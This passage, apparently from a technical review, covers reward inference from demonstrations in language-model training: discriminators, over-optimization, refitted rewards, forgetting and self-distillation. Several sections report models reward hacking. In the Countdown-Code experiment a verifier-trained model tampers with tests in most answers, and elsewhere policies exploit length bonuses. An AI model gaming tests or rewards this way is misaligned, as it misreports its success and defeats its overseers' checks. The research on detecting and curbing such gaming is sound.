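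Training on the judge's verdict alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but it made over half the stories ominous in tone, compared with 10% of the human ones. SFT lowered the win rate and made the stories less coherent and more repetitive. When the discriminator was given the full text instead of the descriptions, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories repeatedly rose and fell during training.

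The third task was Countdown-Code. The demonstrations came from o4-mini, which cheated in 10% of them. The model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and every method after SFT started from the SFT model.

| Training | Cheating | Problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | little | little improvement |
| Discriminator alone | little | little improvement |
| Verifier alone | above 96% | below 4% |
| VARL | 1% | about 60%, up from 20% |

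The verifier-only result held with no KL penalty and with penalties of two strengths. Damani and colleagues explain that a KL penalty adds up changes to individual tokens, but a cheating answer can differ from the SFT model's output in only a few important tokens. The discriminator instead judges the returned files as a whole. Adding D to the verifier's score worked much worse on this task than multiplying the two, because a cheating answer still earned the full point for passing.

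VARL clearly cheated less than the model trained on the verifier alone. The experiment shows that a discriminator can stop a flawed verifier from amplifying an error while the model learns to solve more problems. It does not show that reward inference removes an error that SFT would have copied, because SFT also cheated little.

### What the discriminator penalizes

The discriminator never learns that test tampering is wrong. An ideal one's score for a kind of answer, D = p_demo / (p_demo + p_model), depends only on how common that kind is among the demonstrations and among the model's outputs. If it can distinguish only cheating from honest answers, and 10% of the demonstrations cheat, its scores depend on how often the model cheats:

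| Model's rate of cheating | D for a cheating answer | D for an honest answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 96% | 0.09 | 0.96 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.48 |

When the model cheats 96% of the time, an honest answer receives about ten times as much reward as a cheating one, so training pushes the model towards honesty. When it cheats 1% of the time, cheating receives almost twice as much reward as honesty. The discriminator penalizes whatever the model does more often than the demonstrators, whether or not it is wrong, so it would also penalize careful repairs that the engineers rarely made. Ideal matching therefore would not push cheating below the demonstrators' rate of 10%.

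Adding the verifier makes the predicted outcome worse, because in this task a cheating answer can always pass while an honest attempt may fail. Suppose honest attempts succeed 60% of the time. If 10% of passing answers are cheats, D is 0.50 for both kinds, but the average reward is only 0.30 for an honest attempt, compared with 0.50 for a cheating one. The average rewards are equal only when cheats make up about 21% of passing answers, or 14% of all attempts.

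Damani and colleagues measured a cheating rate of 1%, so the ideal discriminator does not explain their result. The rate rose around step 30 of training and soon fell back to near zero. They suggest that it fell because, once cheating had become common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign of the model's work. That fits the first row of the table but does not explain why the rate settled below the demonstrators' 10%.

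This could be because half of the model's answers in each discriminator batch come from its recent output and the other half from a random sample of all its passing answers so far, including some from the early burst of cheating. If cheating appears in 30% of the stored answers but only 1% of recent ones, it appears in 15.5% of the model's answers in the batch. The discriminator then scores cheating at 0.39 and honesty at 0.52, so training keeps discouraging cheating after the model has almost stopped. Cheating's share of the stored answers falls as honest ones accumulate, and below about 19% the effect would reverse. Damani and colleagues added the stored answers to keep training stable, and do not report how many of them involved cheating.

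The discriminator also stops updating while it classifies at least 80% of the latest answers correctly, so it can lag behind the model. If it used only cheating to tell demonstrations from the model's outputs, and its accuracy was measured on equal numbers of each, updates would resume once the model's cheating rate fell below 70%. The pause is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The model's cheats may also have looked different from o4-mini's. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning after SFT seemed to make the model cheat mostly in one stereotyped way. A discriminator that reads whole files could identify cheats of that kind as the model's and score them low, even while cheating was rarer in the model's outputs than in the demonstrations.

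Repeating the run without the stored answers would test the first explanation. Raising the share of cheating demonstrations to 30% or 60% would show more directly whether VARL cheats more as that share rises. Damani and colleagues caution that VARL won't always prevent reward hacking, but say it can discourage hacking when the demonstrations contain good behaviour.

### When most demonstrators share an error

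If 60% of the engineers' patches edited tests but only 20% of the assistant's did, the ideal discriminator would score a test edit at 0.75 and a repair at 0.33. Training would then teach the assistant to edit tests more often. More demonstrations from the same engineers would not help, as with misconceptions that most experts share.

Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2020), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations*, show that a learner copies errors because its goal is to match the demonstrations. If some demonstrations come from experts and the rest from non-experts, a learner that matches the data perfectly reproduces both kinds of behavior in the same proportions.

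One proposed method aims to recover only the experts' behaviour without anyone labelling the demonstrations. It changes the discriminator's loss so that, for any example, the losses for calling it expert and non-expert add to the same constant. Under the method's assumptions, mixing bad demonstrations into the expert set then only rescales the total loss and adds a constant, so the best discriminator is still the one that separates expert from non-expert behaviour. For examples of non-expert behaviour, the method uses demonstrations that the discriminator has classified as bad. In simulated robot tasks, it was more robust to bad demonstrations than earlier methods.

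This could suit the company's data, where 95% of patches are good, but Tangkaratt and colleagues assume that α is above one half. Their setup distinguishes experts only by their larger numbers. If most patches edited tests, the same reasoning would treat those patches as expert work and the honest repairs as noise.

With labels, imitation learning can work even when most demonstrations are bad. In *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) ask people to give some demonstrations a confidence score r, the probability that a good demonstrator produced them. A classifier estimates the scores for the rest, and the discriminator weights each demonstration by r/α, where α is the share of demonstrations that are good. Suppose 60% of patches edit the tests and the other 40% repair the code. If reviewers recognize every test edit, each edit gets a weight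 of 0 and each repair gets 1/0.4, or 2.5, so the discriminator learns only from the repairs.

SFT could use the same weights or drop the bad patches. Khalifa and colleagues kept cheating near zero by dropping them. Once someone has identified the errors, training can avoid them without inferring a reward.

In VARL, a reliable verifier can correct a shared error too. If the company kept its tests where the assistant couldn't change them, editing a test would no longer make a patch pass. Patches that left the fault in place and failed the tests would earn zero reward, however many engineers had submitted them. But a patch that used a special case to hide the fault from every test would still pass, and if most engineers wrote patches like that, the discriminator would favour them.

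To address errors that the verifier accepts, Moya and colleagues propose auditing a sample of passing answers and using the results to correct each training update. They prove that this can make cheating less likely and correct answers more likely if the correction is strong enough to outweigh the incentive to cheat that the verifier creates. In their language-model experiment, training on the verifier alone raised the reward but lowered correctness, and adding audits reversed that decline.

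## What happens when an inferred reward is optimized

Suppose the company fits a reward that separates its engineers' patches from the assistant's early attempts. The engineers comment their code slightly more than the assistant does, so the reward includes a small bonus for comments. This does little harm on patches like those in the data. But when the assistant is trained to maximize this reward, it may start writing patches with 300 lines of comments. Neither the engineers nor the early assistant wrote such patches, so fitting never tested the reward on them.

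Beyond some point, further training against an inferred reward raises the score but lowers the quality the score was meant to measure. Researchers call this over-optimization. The reward model's high accuracy on held-out examples doesn't rule it out, because those examples come from the same sources as the training data. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, concludes that many reward models become unreliable on unfamiliar questions, and that their accuracy may not predict how well they work in training.

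### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect using a large reward model in place of human judges. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimized responses against the smaller models and tracked the large model's score, which they treated as true quality. It rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves were

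choosing the best of n responses: true quality = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: true quality = d × (a − b × log d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model and the method. In the first formula, quality peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. In the second, it returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. More training data for the reward model improved the results and reduced over-optimization.

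Random error in the reward explains only part of this. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, picking high-scoring responses improves quality by half as much as the scores suggest, but quality still keeps rising. For quality to fall, the reward must also have another kind of error, such as a bonus for comments that keeps growing where there is no data.

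Later work supports the basic finding. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train no separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much the peak improves with more data. They trained reward models on M comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. Peak quality grew roughly with the square root of log M, which rises by only 40% over this 500-fold increase in data. In their theory, the amount of optimization a reward can support, measured by KL divergence, grows with log M, so ten times as many comparisons add only about 2.3 to it.

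Aouad and colleagues tested ways of selecting among existing responses but did not train policies. All these experiments also used comparisons that recorded which response was better. A reward inferred from demonstrations is usually trained only on which response the demonstrator wrote, so more demonstrations can't correct errors that the demonstrators share.

### A reward with eight features

Wiliński and colleagues tested a reward inferred from demonstrations. Their method, PARED, reduces each response to eight numbers: a helpfulness score, a harmlessness score, the shares of five topics, and the length. Another language model, Gemma 3-27B, supplies the two scores. The discriminator is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their products, so a developer can read its weights.

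GPT-5.1 wrote the 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children, in response to requests from a public collection. Each audience had its own discriminator. The main policy was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained either directly or after SFT on the same demonstrations. An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared each trained model with the original on 400 held-out prompts per audience. It judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers excluded pairs where the order changed its verdict.

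In the table, 50% means the judge preferred the trained and original models equally often. A frozen reward stays fixed during policy training, while a refitted one is updated on the policy's recent outputs. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy without a separate reward model, using pairs of responses that here each consisted of a demonstration and a saved model response.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 3-4B |
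| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| PARED, refitted, no SFT | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| PARED, refitted, after SFT | 85.8% | 61.8% |
| PARED, frozen, no SFT | 67.0% | not reported |
| PARED, frozen, after SFT | 58.1% | not reported |
| DPO after SFT | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| Average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores as reward, after SFT | 73.8% | 75.9% |

On Qwen, refitting after SFT gave the best result. Rewarding the simple average of the two AI scores did worse than SFT alone, so learning from the demonstrations how to weigh the features seems to have helped. On Gemma, however, the simple average did much better than PARED. PARED's improvement over SFT on Gemma came mainly from responses to children, with no improvement for adults.

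The effect of running SFT before PARED also varied. With 500 demonstrations, Qwen reached 57.9% after SFT alone and about 65% with PARED, whether or not SFT came first. On a different set of prompts, with demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2, PARED reached 71.7% without SFT and 66.6% after it, compared with 56.1% for SFT alone.

Wiliński and colleagues also used their reward to choose the best of 16 responses from another model, GPT-OSS-20B. The discriminator's accuracy, measured by AUC (the chance that a random demonstration scores higher than a random model response), was 0.83 for adults and 0.91 for children. Yet the chosen response beat a random alternative only 58.2% of the time, and the result for adults alone, 54.1%, could have been due to chance. The researchers suggest that the candidates were too similar to one another.

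One of their controls suggests another possible reason. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of responses, one with the demonstrators' instructions and one without, the AUC was only 0.68, compared with 0.88 for the original comparison across both audiences. The discriminator may have learned partly to recognize which model wrote a response, which doesn't help it choose among 16 responses from the same model.

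### Frozen and refitted rewards

When the reward stayed frozen after SFT, Qwen's average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. The AUC fell to 0.076, meaning that the model's responses received a higher reward than the demonstrations about 92% of the time. But the judge rated the model much worse than the SFT model it started from.

The discriminator's positive weights on length and its square help explain this. If we ignore length's interactions with the other features, lengthening a response from 574 to 1,480 tokens multiplied the discriminator's odds that it was a demonstration by about 11 for adults and 8 for children.

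Refitting prevented this while keeping length as a feature. Responses grew only from 553 to 648 tokens, and the AUC stayed near 0.54. The judge preferred the refitted model to the frozen one 84.2% of the time.

Without SFT, the frozen run had no such increase in length, and a direct comparison with the refitted model was inconclusive. This difference may arise because SFT left the discriminator little to learn. At the start of the refitted run, its AUC was 0.52 after SFT, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.83 without SFT. When demonstrations and model outputs are so similar, the discriminator may rely on small accidental differences, which optimization then exaggerates. If so, freezing a reward is riskier after SFT, which is when developers usually start reinforcement learning.

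When Wiliński and colleagues removed length from the features, freezing the reward instead of refitting it lowered the win rate only slightly, from 84.6% to 83.7% after SFT and from 84.6% to 83.2% without SFT.

These results have limits, most of which Wiliński and colleagues point out. The demonstrations came from AI models. A single AI judge measured quality, and it may favour longer answers or a certain style. The error margins don't cover variation between training runs. The experiments covered two model families, one set of features and two audiences. Win rates also don't measure how often a model gave a harmful answer.

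Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) found a similar failure with a discriminator that takes the full text as input. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, they trained Qwen and Llama models on responses from GPT-5. With a frozen discriminator, a model began to exploit the reward after about 300 training steps, and its responses reached 1,300 tokens. When they kept training the discriminator alongside the model, they saw no reward hacking over thousands of steps.

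### Refitting as another form of imitation

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove what an ideal reward of this kind converges to. If a reward model learns to score demonstrations above a second set of responses, its ideal score is

r(x, y) = log p(y | x) − log q(y | x) + a constant for each prompt

where p is the demonstrator's probability for the response and q is its probability in the second set. A frozen reward uses the starting policy π₀ for q. A continually refitted one uses the current policy π. Combining this with the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β gives

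frozen: log π = log π₀ + (1/β) × (log p − log π₀) + a constant

refitted: log π = log π₀ + (1/(1 + β)) × (log p − log π₀) + a constant

The policy moves past the demonstrator when the reward is frozen and β is below 1. Refitting the reward always keeps the multiplier below 1, so the policy stops between its starting point and the demonstrator, no matter how weak the penalty is.

Suppose the engineers edit tests in 5% of their patches. This table shows how often the assistant would end up doing so:

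| β | Frozen, starting at 20% | Refitted, starting at 20% | Frozen, starting at 1% | Refitted, starting at 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 10.3% | 5% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.1% | 8.1% | 21.5% | 2.9% |
| 0.1 | almost 0% | 5.7% | almost 100% | 4.3% |

Optimizing a frozen reward exaggerates any difference, good or bad, between the demonstrations and the starting model. If the assistant initially edits tests more often than the engineers do, a frozen reward can almost eliminate the habit, but if it initially edits them less often, the reward can make it edit tests almost every time. Refitting the reward prevents this, but it can't bring the rate below the engineers' 5% if the assistant starts above it.

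Yang and colleagues used the frozen formula, with their weight λ in place of 1/β, to train a student to surpass its teacher. At weights below 1, the student's accuracy and response length were between those of the teacher and the reference model. Its responses kept getting longer as the weight increased. They suggest that the instability at high weights arises when the student exploits tokens whose reward is large only because of bias in the teacher and reference models.

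PARED's results only partly fit the idea that refitting is imitation. Without SFT, refitting reduced the distance from the demonstrations, measured across the eight features, by 69% for Qwen but only 10% for Gemma. After SFT, refitting roughly tripled Qwen's distance, from 0.0075 to 0.0236, even though the judge preferred the refitted model's responses.

This may be because each update to PARED's reward keeps half the weight on the initial data, including responses from the starting policy. In the ideal case with almost no KL penalty, training stops when the average of the starting and current policies matches the demonstrator. If the assistant started by editing tests 8% of the time, it would end at 2%, overshooting the engineers' 5%. Stored answers could have had a similar effect in Damani and colleagues' experiment with cheating demonstrations.

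The change in length doesn't fit this explanation, however. The responses started slightly longer than the demonstrations, so overshooting should have shortened them, but they got longer. The judge may have favored the extra detail.

Mixing in old responses can also make refitting more stable. A reward model that learns only from the latest outputs can stop penalizing a fault that is temporarily absent from them. Ma and colleagues filled half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from recent steps. Averaged over four test sets, this improved judged quality by 1 to 2 percentage points over using only current outputs. In one run, the discriminator also did worse than chance on new responses only once, compared with six times without the mixing.

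*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces another weakness of refitting to the pairwise loss. For a given average score, the loss is lowest when all the model's responses to a prompt score the same. The discriminator can therefore recognize demonstrations well while barely distinguishing the model's better responses from its worse ones. GRPO, the training algorithm, rescales the scores within each group of responses, so small scoring errors can become large training signals. In a standard run, about 15% of groups had closely bunched scores.

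### Partial remedies

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, whether the movement improves its outputs or exploits the reward. PARED's frozen run already used this penalty, with β set to 0.01. Gao and colleagues found that changing the penalty's strength did not improve true quality at a given KL divergence, so the penalty worked much like stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

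Early stopping requires some way to tell when quality has peaked. Gao and colleagues could track true quality because they had defined it themselves. A developer with only demonstrations could stop when the AUC drops below 0.5, meaning that the model's responses usually outscore the demonstrations. This rule would have caught PARED's failure with a frozen reward. But the AUC could also drop below 0.5 because the assistant had become better than the engineers. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs outside evidence, such as tests the assistant can't change. Ye and colleagues used outside evidence even though they refitted the reward. They saved the model at regular intervals and, among the versions whose responses were not too long, picked the one that an AI judge scored highest.

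Restricting the features worked well in PARED once the researchers knew that length was the problem. But a developer may not know in advance which feature the policy will exploit, and the policy can't learn from the reward anything that the reward's features leave out. And in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, correcting for length did not reduce over-optimization and may have made it worse.

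Another approach is to train several reward models and use their average or their lowest score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) supports this as a partial remedy. Using the lowest score is cautious in the same way as planning for the worst reward that fits the demonstrations. It helps when the models disagree about an unfamiliar response. But if they all learned to reward comments from the same patches, even the lowest score will favour more comments.

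Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested both versions as part of a different remedy, collecting new judgments as the policy changes. In each of four rounds, they used a large reward model in place of people to compare the policy's latest responses, then refitted a smaller reward model and trained the policy on it. Over-optimization decreased from round to round, but most methods improved little after the third, and some over-optimization remained. Combining the reward models from different rounds worked no better than training one on all the comparisons collected so far.

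Restarting each round from the SFT model was the most reliable choice, because policies that had already over-optimized were hard to repair. These experiments used small models, and the policy had 410 million parameters.

New judgments avoid the main drawback of refitting to demonstrations, because a judge can prefer a new response to anything the demonstrators wrote. Training on the reward can then improve the policy beyond the demonstrators' level and still correct it when it starts to exploit a flaw in the reward. But the company's reviewers would have to compare the assistant's latest patches in every round and recognize a good repair that no engineer had thought of.

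## Whether the gains come from the reward or from training on the model's own outputs

Suppose the company trains one coding assistant with SFT and another with the full reward-inference loop, and the second edits fewer tests and refuses more requests for malware. The inferred reward might explain the improvement, but the second assistant was also trained on its own patches, which might have produced the same improvement without any reward model.

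These two changes allow four kinds of training:

| | Trains on responses from another source, or saved earlier | Trains on responses the model has just written |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No fitted reward | SFT | A demonstrator or other teacher corrects the model's responses |
| Fitted reward | The reward selects stored responses for the model to imitate | The full reward-inference loop |

Unlike SFT, the full loop uses an inferred reward and trains on the model's own outputs, so comparing the two can't show which change helped. Comparing methods that differ in only one of these changes shows its effect. The changes may also depend on each other. If a reward helps only when it scores the mistakes the model currently makes, neither change would help much alone.

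### What models forget during fine-tuning

Training a model on one task often makes it worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, an assistant that refused to write malware might agree to after training on software patches.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool calls, using either SFT or reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. Because training settings affect how much a model learns and forgets, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached. For the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities much better than SFT. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with a sharp decline in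 those abilities.

They found that the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured only on prompts from the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. It accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image classifier, which they could train many more times. Changes in the model's weights or internal activations were much worse predictors.

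Suppose for one kind of bug, the assistant writes repair A 30% of the time, writes repair B 10% of the time, and fails the other 60%. Reinforcement learning that accepts either repair can only strengthen what the assistant already writes. If it preserves the ratio of A to B, the assistant ends up writing A 75% of the time and B 25%. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this policy has the smallest KL(π ‖ π₀) of any that is always correct, which here is log(1/0.4), or 0.92. If the engineers always write repair B, SFT teaches the assistant to do the same, which is equally correct but has a divergence of log(1/0.1), or 2.30.

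The divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π₀ ‖ π), predicted forgetting best, but the version in the proof did almost as well, accounting for 93% of the variation in the classifier.

SFT can also keep a model close to the original if the training examples are close to what the original would produce. For the classifier, Shenfeld and colleagues found the correct labels closest to the model's existing predictions. The model forgot even less after SFT on those labels than after reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a model already trained with reinforcement learning also matched reinforcement learning's trade-off. On-policy training therefore seems to be one convenient way to find a solution close to the original model.

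Reinforcement learning also differs from SFT in making wrong answers less likely. An experiment on the chemistry questions tested whether this explained the result by comparing four methods. GRPO and a simplified form of REINFORCE trained on the model's own answers, while SFT and SimPO trained on answers from elsewhere. Only GRPO and SimPO made wrong answers less likely. The simplified REINFORCE forgot about as little as GRPO, and SimPO's results resembled those of SFT.

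This suggests that information about right and wrong answers doesn't prevent forgetting if the model didn't generate those answers itself. It doesn't show that on-policy training helps without a reward, because both on-policy methods used one. And that reward came from checking answers, not from demonstrations.

### How recent the outputs must be

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, gave all their methods the same check for correctness. Their SFT examples came from a 70-billion-parameter model, and they kept only the correct ones. The reinforcement-learning runs used the same check as a reward. This table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, with the gain on the training task followed by the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points:

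| Training task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

Models trained with REINFORCE usually learned less than those trained with GRPO, but they also forgot little. GRPO's way of scaling rewards therefore seems to affect how much a model learns more than how much it forgets. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions.

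The forgetting after SFT could be extreme. In a conversation test, the original Llama model's answers beat GPT-4's answers 41.6% of the time. That rate fell to zero after SFT on arithmetic puzzles, but was 42.0% after reinforcement learning on the same puzzles.

In another version of SFT, the model answered the training questions before training began, then trained on its own correct answers. It still forgot a great deal. When the model instead generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. The outputs therefore need to be fairly recent, but the model doesn't have to generate new ones at every step.

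This result is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the KL explanation. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that a model's own correct answers represent the always-correct behaviour closest to its original behaviour, so imitating them should cause little forgetting. But the model trained on at most five answers per question and may have overfitted to them. In the small models where Chen and colleagues measured it, the KL divergence was many times larger after this training than after GRPO on most tasks.

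Across the experiments, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on general-knowledge questions lost 34.6 points on other tasks after imitating its own early answers and 28.9 after ordinary SFT, even though ordinary SFT moved it further from the original model.

Chen and colleagues also simulated training with simple probability curves. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than imitation when the model began with separate peaks for old and new behaviour, but more when it began with a single peak. Even with separate peaks, forgetting began when the new behaviour was far from anything the model already did.

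### On-policy training without a fitted reward

The on-policy methods discussed so far all used a reward for correct answers, which a developer with only demonstrations doesn't have. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that needs only demonstrations and doesn't fit a reward model.

The method uses the same model as both teacher and student. For the coding assistant, the student would see only the bug report, while the teacher would also see an engineer's patch and an instruction to write its own answer. The student would write a patch, and at each token, training would move the student's probabilities towards those the teacher gives for the same text. The student learns to act as if it had seen the demonstration.

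This works only if the model can learn from an example in its prompt. On a tool-use test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the right tool call 42% of the time without a demonstration and 100% of the time with one. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model than an SFT model did, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26.

In one experiment, the model had to learn about natural disasters that happened after its original training, then answer direct questions about them and indirect ones, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year. The model trained with self-distillation got 89% of the direct questions entirely right and scored 98% on the indirect ones, compared with 80% on both for SFT. Part of the gap may come from extra information, because Shenfeld and colleagues mention that the teacher sometimes reads passages of text instead of demonstrations.

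The largest difference was in medical reasoning. Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length before answering, trained on answers that didn't include any reasoning:

| Training | Accuracy | Average response length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.2% | 4,612 tokens |
| SFT | 23.5% | 3,273 tokens |
| Self-distillation | 43.7% | 4,180 tokens |

SFT made the model worse than it was before training, probably because the short demonstrations taught it to reason less. Demonstrations with good reasoning might have reduced the gap.

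A further test on tool use comes closer to isolating the effect of on-policy training. Shenfeld and colleagues kept the same teacher but trained the student on responses the teacher wrote. This did better than SFT on the original demonstrations, so some of the improvement came from the teacher's responses being better training material. But training on the teacher's responses still did worse than training on the student's own. Those two methods used the same teacher and demonstrations, so this comparison is within the top row of the table, although it covers only one task.

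On chemistry questions, the method did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but beat SFT by 4 points at 7 billion parameters and by 7 points at 14 billion. It needs about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and takes about four times as long. Student models also picked up phrases such as "Based on the text…" from teacher models that had been given a text.

Results elsewhere are less consistent. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews on-policy self-distillation for mathematical reasoning. In one study it describes, the method raised a model's success rate on a single attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%, but lowered its chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%. The model became better at its usual approach and worse at finding others. Shenfeld and colleagues saw no such loss on their tasks, even with 128 attempts.

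Another study in the review found that self-distillation could make reasoning models up to 17% worse. The teacher model has seen the solution and doesn't need to reconsider its reasoning, so it gives low probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe". The student model learns to avoid these words too, although it still needs to reconsider.

The review also reports that a related self-distillation method learned new tasks quickly and then collapsed, while reinforcement learning with one reward per response retained more. Both methods train on the model's own outputs, so something else must explain the difference, and the training signal is an obvious candidate.

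### The reward hidden in self-distillation

Shenfeld and colleagues show that self-distillation can also be seen as reward inference. They start from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty that keeps the policy near its current version, πₖ. Rearranging the formula for the best policy, π*, as in the maximum-entropy form, gives the reward

r(x, y) = β × [log π*(y | x) − log πₖ(y | x)] + a constant for each prompt

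Normally, the best policy π* is unknown. Shenfeld and colleagues assume that the model behaves like π* once it has seen a demonstration c. Leaving out β and the constant, the reward becomes

r(x, y, c) = log π(y | x, c) − log πₖ(y | x)

Suppose the assistant writes a repair with probability 0.2, and with probability 0.6 after seeing an engineer's patch. The reward for that repair is log(0.6/0.2), or 1.10. If seeing the patch lowers the probability of a test edit from 0.10 to 0.02, the reward for that edit is log(0.02/0.10), or −1.61. The student's average reward is the negative of KL(student ‖ teacher), so reducing this divergence is the same as raising the average reward.

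This complicates the claim that the method uses no reward. However, a similar rearrangement produces a reward for almost any policy, so the formula is weak evidence that the method uses one. More importantly, the method fits no separate reward model. It needs a demonstration for the same bug report to score a patch, so it can't score patches for bugs that no engineer has fixed. A patch's score also changes whenever the model does.

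The algorithm used in practice differs from the derivation too. Shenfeld and colleagues got their best results by minimizing the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(teacher ‖ student), which the derivation does not cover. Their teacher is also a running average of recent versions of the student.

The implicit reward depends on how the model interprets the demonstration. If an engineer's patch edits a test, the teacher might also edit the test, or it might recognize the edit as a shortcut and repair the fault instead. The model's interpretation then replaces an error model, but the developer has not written down or checked that interpretation. Shenfeld and colleagues used expert demonstrations and left flawed ones to future work.

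### The case for the reward

Swamy and colleagues argue that training on a model's own outputs can't explain the gains by itself, because sampling creates no new information. They prove one version of this for demonstrations. SPIN makes each demonstration more likely and the model's own response less likely. With a linear loss, the expected update is exactly the same as in SFT, because the part that comes from the model's own responses averages to zero:

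average of ∇log π(y | x) over y drawn from π = sum over y of ∇π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of a model's responses add up to 1, so making them all less likely to the same degree changes nothing on average. On-policy training can have an effect only if something, such as a reward or a teacher, weights some responses differently from others. In SPIN's usual loss, the size of each update depends on the responses, so this proof doesn't apply to it.

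The argument is consistent with the results on forgetting, because sampling can help the model retain what it learned earlier even though it provides no information about what the engineers wanted.

Swamy and colleagues' experiments used preferences instead of demonstrations. They trained models to summarize online posts, using people's choices between pairs of summaries. One group of models learned directly from the pairs. For the other, a reward model first learned from the same pairs, then ranked 25 new summaries of each post by the model being trained. The model trained on the best and worst of the 25, with the same loss and the same number of updates as the first group. Swamy and colleagues report how often GPT-4o preferred each model's summaries to human-written ones:

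| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Then directly on the pairs | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Or on its own summaries, ranked by the reward model | 56.1% | 60.8% |

The last two rows differ both in whether they use a separate reward model and in where the summaries come from, so comparing them has the same problem as comparing SFT with the full loop. Swamy and colleagues' case for the reward therefore depends on ruling out other explanations. They report evidence that the gains don't come solely from staying closer to the original model, from a computational advantage of sampling, or from training the reward on more varied data, though they can't rule out some effect from each.

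Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on the generation–verification gap. Checking an answer is easier than producing one, so a reward can be easier to learn than a policy. They say that similar arguments apply to SFT, but their proof about demonstrations shows that two methods give the same result, not that learning a reward is better.

They also doubt that on-policy training helps by letting models practice recovering from their own errors, since a language model can't delete a token it has written. This objection is weaker for models that reason before answering, because they can write that an attempt failed and try another.

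### A fitted reward against other on-policy methods

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2026), in *Escaping the Verifier*, infer a reward from demonstrations alone. In their method, RARO, one model acts as both policy and critic. The policy reasons about a question and answers it. The critic compares that answer with an expert's and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The critic earns a reward for picking correctly, the policy earns one when the critic picks the policy's answer instead, and each earns a partial reward for a tie.

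They tested it on a puzzle where four numbers must be combined to make 24, general mathematics problems, and writing poems. The puzzle and mathematics columns show accuracy. The poetry column shows how often GPT-5, acting as judge, preferred the model's poem to the expert's.

| Training | Puzzle, 1.5B | Mathematics, 1.5B | Mathematics, 7B | Poetry, 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.0% | 29.6% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
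| SFT | 40.7% | 35.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 40.4% | 33.0% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| Reward from the model's own probabilities | 2.2% | 37.7% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 41.3% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reward from an answer checker | 57.7% | 50.9% | 66.2% | not applicable |

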